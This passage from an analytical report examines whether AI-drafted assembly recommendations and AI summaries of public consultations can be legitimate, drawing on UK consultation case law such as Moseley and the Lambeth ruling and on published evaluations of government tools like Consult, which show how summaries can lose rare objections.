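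The number of people who get practice also matters. Tessler and colleagues argue that the benefits of meeting in person have to be weighed against the exclusion of the many people who are affected by a decision but have no seat. An assembly of 50 may train its members well but gives no practice to anyone else in the city. An AI-mediated exercise with 5,000 people might give each person less practice but reach far more of them. Whether an hour of writing and ranking builds any lasting ability is unknown, so it isn't yet clear which approach is better.

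### Two assemblies with the same text

A harder test is to keep the text the same and change only how it is written. Two assemblies of 50 people hear the same experts, and both vote 45 to 5 that the council should close Mill Street to cars at weekends from April to October, except for disabled residents. In one assembly, the members (the writers) spend a weekend writing that recommendation. In the other, each member (the approvers) types an opinion, a model produces the same words in a minute, and the members approve them without discussion.

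A month later, the council wants to know whether a father may drive his disabled daughter home on a Saturday. The writers included the exception because one of them had this problem, so they can explain what they meant. The approvers never discussed it and have no shared intention to explain. They could meet and decide, but that would be a new decision. If nobody asks them, officials will decide what the exception means and act in the assembly's name. This matters for legitimacy because the writers have authorised more than the approvers have, even though the words are identical.

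The five people who voted against the closure are also in different positions in the two groups. Suppose they feared that traffic would move to a street with a primary school. Among the writers, they could raise this with the majority, who had to change the plan, give a reason for keeping it or visibly fail to find one. Among the approvers, they typed their objection and never learned whether any other member had read it. Pressly explains that deliberative democrats think outvoted citizens should accept a decision partly because others took their arguments seriously. The minority among the approvers has only the voting rule as a reason to accept the decision. This is also a difference in legitimacy, and a more serious one, because it affects people who did not want the text at all.

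The assembly members who wrote their own text also got a weekend's practice at deliberating. That is a good reason for a council to pay for the weekend, but it gives a resident of Mill Street no grounds for rejecting the other assembly's recommendation, just as a jury's verdict is no less valid if the trial didn't make the jurors better at deliberating. Education could still affect legitimacy in the long run, because if people lose the ability to criticize a draft, their approval of one will mean less.

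Participants who write the recommendation themselves may be more committed to it, and so keener to defend it in public or to check on the council's progress a year later. This could greatly affect whether the closure happens. Tessler and colleagues accept that a policy with support in principle may fail in practice if the participants do not trust one another. But people can become attached to a bad text simply because they worked hard on it. Their attachment is evidence that they see the text as legitimate, but it does not by itself give the text a better claim to speak for the group.

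The comparison changes if the weekend went differently. Suppose one confident writer drafted the recommendation overnight and the other writers, who were tired, passed it before lunch. The approvers, meanwhile, spent two days criticizing the model's draft, tried four other versions and returned to the original words. The approvers have then worked out what they meant by the exception and answered their minority, while the writers have done neither. Legitimacy therefore depends much more on whether members argued about the wording than on who produced the first version.

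The critics are right that arguing over the text is part of what makes it the group's own, and that a vote cannot replace this. Members do not also have to write the first draft, but in practice the two may be hard to separate. The main attraction of drafting with a model is that it saves the weekend members would spend writing, and if organisers cancel that weekend, members also lose their chance to argue over the text.

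Unlike citizens' assemblies, public consultations usually involve no discussion among respondents that a model could replace. Anyone who rejects a model's summary because writing is part of deliberating must also reject a summary written by a civil servant.

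## The case that officials must read the responses and answer for them

On the third view of legitimacy, the summary of a consultation is a public body's own account of what it heard before making a decision that is its to make, so respondents do not need to write or approve it. They can demand that an identifiable person or office consider what they sent, give reasons for the decision, and defend the decision if they object.

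On this view, AI may do any part of the work as long as officials still read the responses and answer for them. A model could sort 5,000 responses for officials to study, for example. The condition probably isn't met if the model's summary goes straight to a minister and nobody has looked at the responses, however good the summary is. Civil servants' summaries are easier to defend here than under the argument about deliberation, because legitimacy depends on who listens rather than who chooses the words.

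This view also offers people less than the other two views do. Assembly members who approve a text have some power over it, but an authority can listen carefully to a respondent and then do the opposite of what they asked.

### What the law requires

Judges have written much of this view into UK law. The UK Supreme Court, in its press summary of *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), gives four requirements for a fair consultation. Lawyers call them the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case against Brent council:

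1. The authority consults while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It gives enough reasons for them to allow an intelligent response.
3. It leaves people enough time to consider the proposals and reply.
4. It conscientiously takes the responses into account before it finalises anything.

The fourth, conscientious consideration, matters most for AI. *Transport Action Network Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (Lieven, 2025), a High Court judgment on national roads policy, collects earlier rulings on what this involves. An authority must take account of the majority view but need not adopt it. It need not address every detail, or write a fully reasoned reply when there are many responses, but there should be evidence that it considered the important points.

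In a passage from *Moseley* that Lieven quotes, Lord Wilson gave three purposes for fair consultation. It tends to produce better decisions, it spares people a sense of injustice, and it reflects the democratic principle. An accurate AI summary could serve the first purpose as well as one written by a person. Whether it serves the second depends on how people feel about AI sorting their responses. The third is harder to reconcile with AI, because if a consultation lets residents take part in governing their borough, it matters that somebody who governs has paid attention to them.

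In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to invite and consider comments on most proposed rules. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that agencies must also respond to significant comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it paused an air pollution plan for 23 states because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer a concern about what would happen if some states dropped out. A comment can be significant even if only one person makes it, so a list of themes ranked by frequency is a poor guide to which comments need an answer.

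### What a minister may leave unread

Ministers do not read thousands of responses, and courts do not expect them to. In the roads case, a campaign group complained that the transport secretary had not conscientiously considered its arguments for reducing car use. Ministers had received a short submission with 15 annexes, including one that contained the government's response to the consultation and another that named the group and described its objection. Lieven rejected the complaint, partly because the policy was not the place to settle wider transport strategy and partly because the government had considered the arguments and disagreed.

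Lieven relied on *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health*, a 2005 Court of Appeal ruling that decision-makers must know enough to consider everything the law requires them to consider, but need not know everything relevant. The minister's ignorance of certain research did not invalidate the regulations on kava-kava, a herbal product. The judges added that they would have wanted to see the minister's briefing, although both sides accepted a description of it. Australian law is similar. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* explains that ministers may rely on their departments' summaries if these are accurate and include all the material facts.

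A minister can arguably give conscientious consideration to responses that only a model has read. These tests concern what reached the decision-maker, and none of them has a requirement about who wrote it. On this argument, the minister knows enough if the model's summary contains every material point.

The argument for requiring officials to read the responses is that somebody has to decide which points are material. An official who leaves an objection out of a briefing has at least had the chance to judge it unimportant, and a court or a colleague can ask why. If only a model has processed the objection, nobody in the department has made that judgement, and the minister has no good reason to believe the summary is complete, even if it is.

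Huq's *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) offers a way to connect the two arguments. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, an education secretary ordered a council to go ahead with comprehensive schools without finding out whether its plan to keep grammar schools could work. The case established that decision-makers must take reasonable steps to get the information they need. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, these steps should include checking whether the system is suitable and reliable, and that decision-makers should check more thoroughly the more they rely on it. A department running a consultation would need to know how well its tool picks up rare objections in the kind of responses it has received.

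The duty is currently undemanding, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this is strict enough where AI contributes significantly. But Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because a system's reliability may become central to whether the decision was rational.

No challenge to AI analysis of consultation responses appears to have reached a UK court by December 2026. In *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption*, the law firm Jenner & Block expects public bodies' reliance on AI to encourage legal challenges more generally. Until a court rules, the safest reading is that a minister may rely on an AI-drafted summary if officials have checked it against the responses. A summary of responses that nobody opened would be much harder to defend, because "conscientiously"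 describes a person's effort.

### The presentation that Lambeth left out

Officials can overlook an objection even when AI is not involved. In *West Dulwich Action Group v LB Lambeth*, Smith (2025) ruled on traffic restrictions that a London council had approved for a trial period. In the council's consultation, 67.5% of respondents said they were unhappy or very unhappy with the proposals, or with the part they were commenting on.

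Local residents and businesses also sent the council two substantial documents. The first was a letter in December 2023, which officials initially failed to take into account. After a threat of legal action, they produced a 12-page answer to the 12 issues it raised. The second was a 53-page presentation, which the group shared with the councillor responsible for highways in June 2024. It included new survey results, accident data for local roads and an analysis of what happened after the council suspended a similar scheme in Streatham.

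Two highways officers received the presentation by email, but neither wrote the July report on which the council based its decision, and that report does not mention the presentation. Smith concluded that the council had not considered the presentation and that its decision was therefore unlawful. Answering the earlier letter was no defence, because the presentation contained newer and more detailed material. The chance to comment during the trial was no defence either, because accepting it would let the council ignore anyone before a trial began.

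In the same judgment, Smith held that the consultation process as a whole was lawful because nothing had gone "clearly and radically wrong". This was despite some businesses never receiving their consultation letters, and officers at a heated drop-in event all going to lunch at once, which left nobody to talk to people who arrived then. The council's account of the event was accurate in what it included, but Smith called it "a masterclass in selective partial reporting" because of what it omitted. A summary written by a person or an AI can mislead by omission in the same way.

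Software could have lost the presentation too. The group gave it to a councillor, so a tool that analysed only the answers on the consultation website would never have received it. If an officer had uploaded it, the tool might have labelled it "road safety" and "effect on businesses", as it would hundreds of one-line comments. Those labels would have been correct, but the report would still have left out the accident data.

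### Who answers for the mistake

If that had happened and the council had approved the scheme based on the tool's summary, at least four parties would have contributed to the error.

| Party | What it controls | What the residents could do |
|---|---|---|
| The council | The decision and the evidence for it | Complain, or ask a court to review the decision |
| The official who signed off | Whether anyone checked the summary | Ask the council to explain what the official did |
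| The team or company that supplied the tool | The instructions to the model, the tests and the logs | Probably nothing directly; the council can enforce its contract |
| The model's developer | The model and any changes to it | Probably nothing directly |

Huq points out that a public authority remains legally responsible for its decisions when AI assists with them, so the council is accountable. This is the right rule for respondents, who should not have to work out which of four parties lost their objection. It also gives the council a reason to check the tool before using it.

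The rule works only if the council can find out what went wrong. In the real case, an email showed which officers had received the presentation and when. With an AI tool, the equivalent evidence would be the input file, the instructions, the model version and the labels it produced. A council that has not kept these records, or has no contractual right to get them from its supplier, will have to answer for an error it cannot explain.

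In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Weinberg (2026) argues that public bodies are often poorly placed to oversee the AI tools they buy. Weinberg describes institutions with few technical staff that write loose specifications, which vendors interpret generously, and then waive their audit rights or barely use them. Weinberg recommends employing people who can audit the tools and renewing contracts only after a real audit. In the press release *MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, the campaign group Open Rights Group also complains of too little scrutiny when the UK government buys AI.

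Responsibility is divided even when the government builds the tool. A team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed Consult, which extracts themes from consultation responses for other departments. DSIT's *Consult*, a transparency record published in May 2025, names the team's director as the senior responsible owner. It lists no external supplier, although the tool then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud service. Each department that uses Consult handles complaints about its own consultation, so a health official could have to explain an omission caused by instructions that another department's staff wrote. The Department for Transport built its tool with Google Cloud and the Alan Turing Institute, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*.

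### What each safeguard would catch

Two sets of principles from 2026 cover most of the proposed safeguards. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) sets out five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Under these principles, officials should remain able to do the work without the model, check its output against original sources and look for groups it has under-represented. A named person should answer for each decision to which the model contributes.

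*Democracy's Compression Problem*, a Reboot Democracy blog post by the legal scholar Beth Simone Noveck, focuses on the people whose views the software condenses. It sets five standards: fidelity to what they said, preservation of plurality and disagreement, traceability to the evidence, contestability by those represented, and a clear link between what an institution hears and what it decides. This list offers respondents more than CRAFT does because it includes their right to dispute the summary. Both are proposals, and neither includes a test of whether following it prevents errors. The Lambeth presentation can serve as a rough test if we imagine that an officer uploaded it and the tool reduced it to two labels.

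**Transparency records.** A transparency record tells outsiders how a tool works. DSIT's record sets out Consult's steps in enough detail to show where an objection could disappear:

1. A model adds background to the consultation question.
2. It classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It lists the topics in batches of responses, grouped by that classification.
4. It merges similar topics from different batches into one shorter list.
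5. It rewords the topics, removing language that takes a side.
6. It matches each response to any topics that apply and gives a reason for each match.

A specific objection could be merged into a broader topic at step 4 and lose its force at step 5. For example, "The closure will send lorries past the school" might become "traffic displacement". An official who has read the record would know to look for this, but the record describes the tool only in general, so the official could not learn from it that the tool had done this to a particular presentation.

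The Consult record also mentions unresolved legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". It describes the tool before deployment, so DSIT may have settled some of these concerns since.

Fourie and colleagues recommend fuller disclosure as a model's role moves from wording to substance. They follow this advice, stating that a model helped collect and synthesise their sources and drafted their summary table. A consultation report could likewise state which sections are based on AI-generated themes and who checked them.

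A traceable summary lets a reader catch invented or exaggerated claims, but not omissions, because an omitted point leaves no claim to trace. To find omissions, someone has to start from each response and check where it ended up. Consult's last step should make it easy to list the responses that match no topic. The Lambeth presentation would not be on that list, because it would have its two labels, so an official would have to compare it with the report's text under "road safety".

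**A right to contest the summary.** The residents would have noticed the missing accident data at once. Weinberg proposes that participants see how a tool categorised their contributions, and that organisers let them correct the synthesis before it reaches decision-makers. Timing is essential because correcting it after the decision may require a lawsuit. Weinberg gives the hypothetical example of a healthcare consultation with 15,000 responses in three languages. Many Spanish-speaking respondents worry about care for undocumented residents, but the summary reduces this to "access and affordability". People need to see more than a label, because a respondent told only that their comment falls under "access" might well agree without realising that the summary leaves out their specific concern.

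This safeguard is easier to provide at an in-person meeting than in an open consultation. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes how people using Dembrane, the tool that the assembly in Luxembourg used, can discuss and correct the analysis before they leave. Respondents to a consultation would have to come back, and few did in Camden. Those who return will often be organised groups with time and advisers, like the one in Dulwich. Their corrections would improve the summary but might also tilt it in their favour, so officials would still have to protect the interests of those who did not return.

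UK respondents have no general right of this kind. Since February 2026, data protection law has let people contest significant decisions based on their personal data and made by automated processing alone. Huq notes that these safeguards do not apply where a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influences the result. A policy decision that a minister takes after reading an AI-assisted summary would almost certainly fall outside them. According to DSIT's record, Consult has no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions. That reason is insufficient, because Lambeth's report made no decision either, yet its omission was enough to make the council's decision unlawful.

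An official who approves a summary could in principle catch any error in it, including the omission of a document that never reached the tool. Under DSIT's plan for Consult, civil servants review the themes, can edit any of the output and do further analysis before writing the report. How many errors they catch depends on what they read before they sign off.

### When signing off becomes routine

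An official who has approved forty good summaries will probably look less closely at the forty-first. The time AI saves also discourages close reading. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a blog post by MHCLG Digital at England's housing ministry, reports that in an initial trial of a tool for planning consultations, the time needed to analyse responses fell from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. An officer who then read every response would lose nearly all of that saving. Little has been published on how often officials correct what such tools produce, so nobody can say how common careless approval is.

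The courts may not do much to discourage careless approval. On another point in the roads case, Lieven held that the transport secretary could "be assumed to have been aware" of a change because the papers mentioned it. That is a sensible way to treat busy ministers, but it gives a signature much the same weight whether or not the minister read the annexes. Careless approval becomes unlawful only if the summary has also missed something important and somebody with the means to sue finds out.

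AI also makes a detailed reply weaker evidence that an authority has listened. Lambeth's 12-page answer to the residents' letter helped persuade Smith that officials had engaged with it, because until recently nobody could write such an answer without reading the letter. A model can now draft a point-by-point reply in a minute. If an official approves it without reading it, the residents get reasons that nobody at the council has weighed.

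Defenders of the third view can answer that senior officials have always signed reports on responses they never saw, even before AI. This is true but only partly reassuring, because a junior official or contractor used to read the responses, which made the signature a second check. If a model does the reading, the signature may be the only check.

A better answer is to define sign-off as a set of tasks. Officials could read a random sample of the responses and look for points that the summary lacks. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which raise concerns about one immigrant neighbourhood. The chance that a random sample of 150 includes at least one of these is

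1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95.

At a minute per comment, the reading would take two and a half hours. The official would very probably see the point that the summary left out, but would still have to notice that it was missing.

The same sample would have only a 1.5% chance of including an objection that a single respondent makes, so somebody also needs to read in full the submissions most likely to contain unique evidence, such as long documents, responses from organisations and anything that matches no theme. They should also ask colleagues for objections that arrived by other routes. Under a rule like this, officials would have found the Lambeth presentation for two separate reasons.

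The authority can then publish how many responses human reviewers read, how they chose them and what they changed in the draft. It can also test the reviewers by adding a few invented objections to a copy of the responses and checking whether they appear in the draft. These steps would not prove that an official thought hard about what people wrote, but there was no proof of that before AI either.

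These checks would take up some of the time that AI saves, though much of the saving would remain for a large consultation. A department that does not have time for them should say in its summary that a machine sorted the responses and nobody checked the result. It would then struggle to persuade a court, or the people who wrote to it, that it had considered the responses conscientiously.

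## How faithfully AI summaries and themes report what people said

Officials who approve an AI-drafted summary will check only part of it, so they need to know which mistakes to look for. Faithfulness is how accurately and completely a text reports what contributors said, including minority views. Two UK government departments have published detailed tests of tools that sort consultation responses, and academic researchers have tested how well language models summarise and reword opinions. The tools label common themes in short answers about as consistently as people do. The evidence about rare points is much thinner, but it suggests that summaries tend to leave them out.

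### Consult's three stages

Consult has two automated stages. Theme generation produces a list of themes, and mapping labels each response with the themes it mentions. Officials sign off the list before mapping begins. At this point, the policy team running the consultation can add, edit and remove themes, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025) by the Incubator for AI, the DSIT team that built Consult.

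After mapping, officials get a dashboard that counts each theme and lets them open the original responses. Human teams work in much the same order, but they usually draw up the list of themes from a subset of the responses. Consult uses all of them, so it could find a theme that a human team's subset lacked. However, the mapping model can use only the themes on the signed-off list, so if the first stage drops an objection and the policy team doesn't notice, even perfect mapping will not recover it.

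The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation received more than 2,000 responses to six open questions. Officials also read every response themselves, according to the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. In the same press release, from May 2025, the UK government said that major consultations would soon go ahead without officials reading every response.

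The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, then used Consult on more than 50,000 responses. The software sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. If that was the total staff time, the experts could have checked only about 3,400 responses at the Scottish trial's median pace of 23 seconds each. The commission's team also read stakeholders' responses in detail.

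Analysing a consultation manually can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The government estimates the total at around 75,000 working days and £20 million a year. In July 2026, DSIT had a waiting list for Consult and planned to roll it out fully across government in 2027.

### How the evaluations score the labels

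The evaluations mostly report an F1 score, which compares the software's labels with a reviewer's. It combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of the software's labels that the reviewer also chose. Recall (R) is the share of the reviewer's labels that the software also chose. The formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. If a reviewer finds two themes in a response and Consult finds only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. The Incubator for AI calculates F1 for each response and averages the scores.

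In the largest published test of Consult, 125 people reviewed its labels for 87,738 answers to 17 questions. The answers came from a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits and employment support.

| Consultation | Size | F1, Consult and reviewers | F1, reviewers and one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | Over 2,000 responses | 0.76 | Not measured |
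| Independent Water Commission | Over 50,000 responses | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups of reviewers) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 87,738 answers reviewed | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of the Scottish responses and 73% of the benefits answers. The Incubator for AI concludes from the benefits test that Consult's labelling is at least as good as a human process, because reviewers agreed with Consult more than with one another.

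That comparison is weaker than it looks because the reviewers in the benefits test all started from Consult's labels and changed the ones they disagreed with. This alone can make reviewers agree more with Consult than with each other. Suppose Consult labels 100 responses, one reviewer changes 20 of them and another changes a different 20. Each reviewer agrees with Consult on 80 responses, but the reviewers agree with each other on only 60. This gap would appear even if all 40 changes corrected real mistakes.

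The government also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of the water commission's two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures are not comparable either, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

An earlier, much smaller test was less favourable to Consult. Two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, apparently without seeing Consult's labels, and a senior adviser decided on the correct answers. DSIT reports that Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70 to 73% for the two advisers. The test gave no credit for partly correct answers, and the developers have had time to improve Consult since. In about 2.5% of cases, the advisers skipped a response, put a label in the wrong place or misapplied the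 method. Consult made none of these mistakes.

The score can also change a great deal with the reviewers and the list of themes. Consult labelled answers that people had submitted to three questions through a campaign on another website. In the first round, it scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second round, with one reviewer per answer, it scored about 0.86. The Incubator for AI found the results encouraging, but the score nearly doubled between two rounds on the same campaign, so it partly measures something other than the software's performance.

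### How a high score can hide a lost theme

Suppose a council consults on a road scheme. Of the themes in the responses, 5,000 people mention parking (theme A) and 50 mention lorries passing a school (theme B). The software makes the following errors:

| Theme | True mentions | Missed | Wrongly added | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: parking | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
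| B: lorries | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Both, pooled | 5,050 | 530 | 510 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The software has missed most of the 50 mentions of lorries, yet the pooled score is about 0.90. It would still be about 0.89 if the software had missed all 50. Averaging the two themes' scores gives 0.70, so the council can at least see that something is wrong.

Consult's evaluators score each response and average the scores rather than pooling all the labels, but rare themes have little effect on the overall score under either method. If 30 of 5,000 responses mention both parking and lorries and the software finds only parking, each of those 30 scores a third of a point lower, but the average falls by only 0.002. Publishing a separate score for each theme would reveal such omissions.

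The Incubator for AI also checked whether reviewers' changes affected the ranking of themes in the benefits consultation. On average, themes moved by half a place, and only 4 of 140 moved by more than two places. This is good evidence that the software identified the most common concerns correctly. But the evaluators left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, which would have excluded lorries in the road example. They did this because a few extra labels can move a rare theme a long way up or down the ranking.

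Reviewers in the benefits consultation added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so they thought Consult missed themes about three times as often as it wrongly added them. They also marked 4.5% of answers "none of the above", meaning that the answer made a real point that no theme on the list covered. That comes to roughly 3,200 of the 70,738 answers in the main round. The Incubator for AI reasonably takes the low percentage as a sign that the list wasn't missing any common theme, but an official looking for overlooked objections should start with those 3,200 answers. Consult could not choose "none of the above" itself, so such answers won't be set aside in a consultation where people do not review the labels.

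### Testing without the software's answers in view

The Department for Transport has its own tool, which uses Google's Gemini models. It works in similar stages but runs several models at once and gives a response a theme only if most of them agree. It also lists "golden insights", points that few people make but that may matter for policy. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, or £1.5 million to £4 million a year across the department.

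The department ran a blind test of the tool, in which people analysed the responses without seeing its output. It also tested the tool in live pilots, in which people started from its output and corrected it.

| | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| People's main themes that the tool also found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for labelling responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Part of the gap probably comes from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. The department acknowledges this risk. The questions also differed, and the department upgraded its models between some of the tests, so the gap does not measure anchoring alone. The blind figures are a safer guide for an authority that wants to know how its tool performs unaided.

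In the blind test, the tool found 90% of the labels that people had assigned, but only 71% of its own labels matched theirs. It erred mainly by adding labels that people had not assigned, the opposite of Consult's error in the benefits consultation. Researchers who reviewed its work in the pilots said that it sometimes "read too much between the lines" or got the sentiment of a response wrong.

For ten questions, the department could also compare how well the tool agreed with people and how well people agreed with one another. It used kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The tool did at least as well as people on nine questions. On eight of those, the people were trained crowd-workers, and on the other, researchers had amended the tool's own labels. The tool did worse on the one question that the department's researchers had labelled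 independently, where kappa was 0.77 between researchers and 0.60 between the tool and the researchers. The difference may be due to chance, as there were only 50 responses, but this was the closest any of these tests came to comparing the tool with the professionals it would replace.

The department relies mainly on human review of the theme list to catch omissions, and says this brings the chance of finding every main theme close to 100%. The pilots cannot confirm that because they used the reviewed list as the correct answer, so the results would not have shown a theme that both the tool and the reviewers missed.

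Reviewers read a random sample, and the department built a calculator to set its size. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each in at least 5% of responses, it recommends reading 120. That is plenty for common themes. But if 25 of the 5,000 people make the same objection, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − 0.995^120 ≈ 0.45.

The same problem affects the figures for golden insights. In the pilots, 90% of the rare points on the final list were already on the tool's list, but reviewers could add a missing one only if it turned up in their sample. In a consultation on driving test bookings, with about 25,600 responses per question, they added none, either because the tool had found every rare point or because the sample contained none of the ones it had missed.

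The department had hoped to flag doubtful labels using the probability a model assigned to its answer, but that probability was close to 100% every time, even when reviewers thought the label was wrong. The department now gives officials a confidence interval for how common each theme is. The interval estimates how much the figure would change with a different sample of respondents, so it doesn't account for wrong labels.

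Neither department found that its software handled some groups' responses consistently worse than others'. In the benefits consultation, reviewers chose "none of the above" for 4.4% of answers from people who reported a disability and 4.4% of answers from people who did not. The transport department compared accuracy by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language on three questions. Its respondents came from an online research platform, and only seven had no formal qualifications, so the test provides little evidence about people who find writing difficult.

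### Why agreement with people is not the same as truth

Even a perfect blind test would show only that software and people label responses alike, and both can make the same mistake. If the theme list for the road scheme contains "traffic displacement" but nothing about a school, a person and a model will both give the lorry objection that label, and the objection will be lost even though they agree completely.

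Analysts can also reasonably disagree about how to label a response. One may treat "buses are too expensive for my children" as a point about fares, and another as a point about families. The Department for Transport calls ground truth "slippery" in this kind of work and concludes that a perfect score often can't be achieved. Scores don't distinguish these reasonable disagreements from misreadings, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that a fifth of the labels are wrong.

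The person who wrote a comment knows best what it meant, and one planning service has let people correct AI summaries of their own comments. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, which serves two councils, developed a tool called PlanAI with the University of Liverpool. It sorts comments on local plans by policy area, chapter or site and summarises each group. MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes a related tool that people used while submitting comments on the new local plan. It summarised each comment immediately and let the person who wrote it amend the summary before sending it.

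Asking people to check the summary of their own comment is the easiest way to catch a misreading, because they are still there and remember what they meant. But this check covers only that one summary. They don't see the software combine their comment with hundreds of others, which is when rare points tend to disappear.

The housing ministry paid £45,000 to test PlanAI with five more planning authorities, including Greenwich and the Liverpool City Region. The authorities used it on recent and older consultations, and planning officers checked whether the summaries captured what people had said. A Liverpool professor involved in the project reported that it had worked well for all five. The ministry gave no accuracy figures in its February 2026 account, so PlanAI's results are hard to compare with those of the other two tools. The large time saving in PlanAI's first trial came from three consultations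 on supplementary guidance.

### Whose views a written summary captures

Labels can be right while the prose written from them is misleading. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes DeliberationBank, a large collection of opinions and ratings for testing written summaries. The researchers asked 300 people in the US for their opinion on each of ten questions, such as tariffs, tipping and online identity, which gave them 3,000 opinions. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, then wrote their own opinion on the question and judged the summary on four points:

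- how well it represented their opinion
- how informative it was
- how neutral it was
- how suitable it was as a basis for policy

The researchers used these judgements to train a small model to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used this model to score summaries by 18 language models against the original opinions. The small model's predictions had a moderate correlation with people's actual judgements, about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect. This was far better than the next best model they tried, which reached roughly 0.20.

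Overall scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. The gap is larger than it looks because the researchers converted human ratings of 1 to 5 into scores of 0.25 to 0.75. On the original five-point scale, the worst model scored about 3.4 and the best about 4. GPT-5 and two Claude 4 models scored nearly as high as GPT-5 Mini, so choosing among the leading models of 2025 would have made little difference. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers see this as a failure to make use of larger groups, but the first 100 opinions may have covered most of the common views.

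To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They defined one minority group as people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them. For the other, they used software to identify opinions whose content was unusual compared with others of the same stance or topic.

| Gap in representation score between majority and minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
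|---|---|---|
| People who thought they were in a minority | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Opinions with unusual content | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

Most models' summaries represented both kinds of minority less well. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result. On the five-point scale, a gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point, which a participant would probably notice, and a gap of 0.02 is about a sixth of a point.

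Very few people belonged to both minorities, those who felt outnumbered and those who expressed unusual opinions. Many people who felt outnumbered had written something ordinary, for example that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data. Some of the most unusual opinions came from people who did not think of themselves as a minority, including one who argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. An organiser who asks participants whether they feel left out will therefore find a different set of people from an organiser who searches the text for unusual arguments.

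Some of the gap may come from the scoring model rather than the summaries. Its training data came mostly from people with common views, so it may underestimate how well a summary represents someone with an unusual or hesitant view. A one-page summary of 1,000 opinions can also reasonably omit some points, such as one participant's comment that AI helped with brewing kombucha. Producing several statements, as generative social choice does, represents sizeable minorities but would not preserve a point that only one person makes.

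### Reasons that nobody gave

Models also add things that people did not say. Lequeu, Labat and colleagues studied this in *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), using contributions to France's 2019 Great National Debate. Five annotators with a background in political science divided 1,231 contributions into separate points. A language model then rewrote each point so that it made sense on its own, and the annotators corrected the rewrites.

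The researchers examined 100 rewrites that the annotators had needed to edit. In 72% of the errors, the model had added analysis or a conclusion that the citizen never expressed, despite instructions not to. For example, if someone writes "cut VAT on food", a model might add "to help poorer households". Many people who want the tax cut would agree with that reason, but the writer may have been a grocer worried about sales. An official who reads the summary will think that people gave a social reason for the cut.

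The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 2 9B, on the annotators' corrections and compared it with GPT-4.1. Additions of this kind fell from 19% of rewrites to 2%. The most common remaining error, in 12% of rewrites, was misunderstanding the point, mostly by oversimplifying it. A department with a few thousand corrected examples from past consultations could probably do something similar, and the small model would run on the department's own computers.

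The rewriting helped software group similar opinions, and its clear, standard style may help people who write less well to get the same treatment as everyone else. Lequeu and colleagues also warn that it can remove feeling, nuance and the contributor's own voice. Before the rewriting, they removed duplicates and contributions shorter than 30 characters or longer than 600, which reduced the collection from 355,000 to 240,000. This was a sensible way to build a dataset, but in a real consultation, a 600-character limit would exclude almost every response that contains detailed evidence.

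The British tests also dealt mainly with short answers. In the benefits consultation, even the answers that took reviewers longest averaged only 70 words. Answers to most of the transport department's questions averaged under 100 words. None of these results shows how well the tools would handle a document like the 53-page presentation that Lambeth overlooked.

### Which errors matter most

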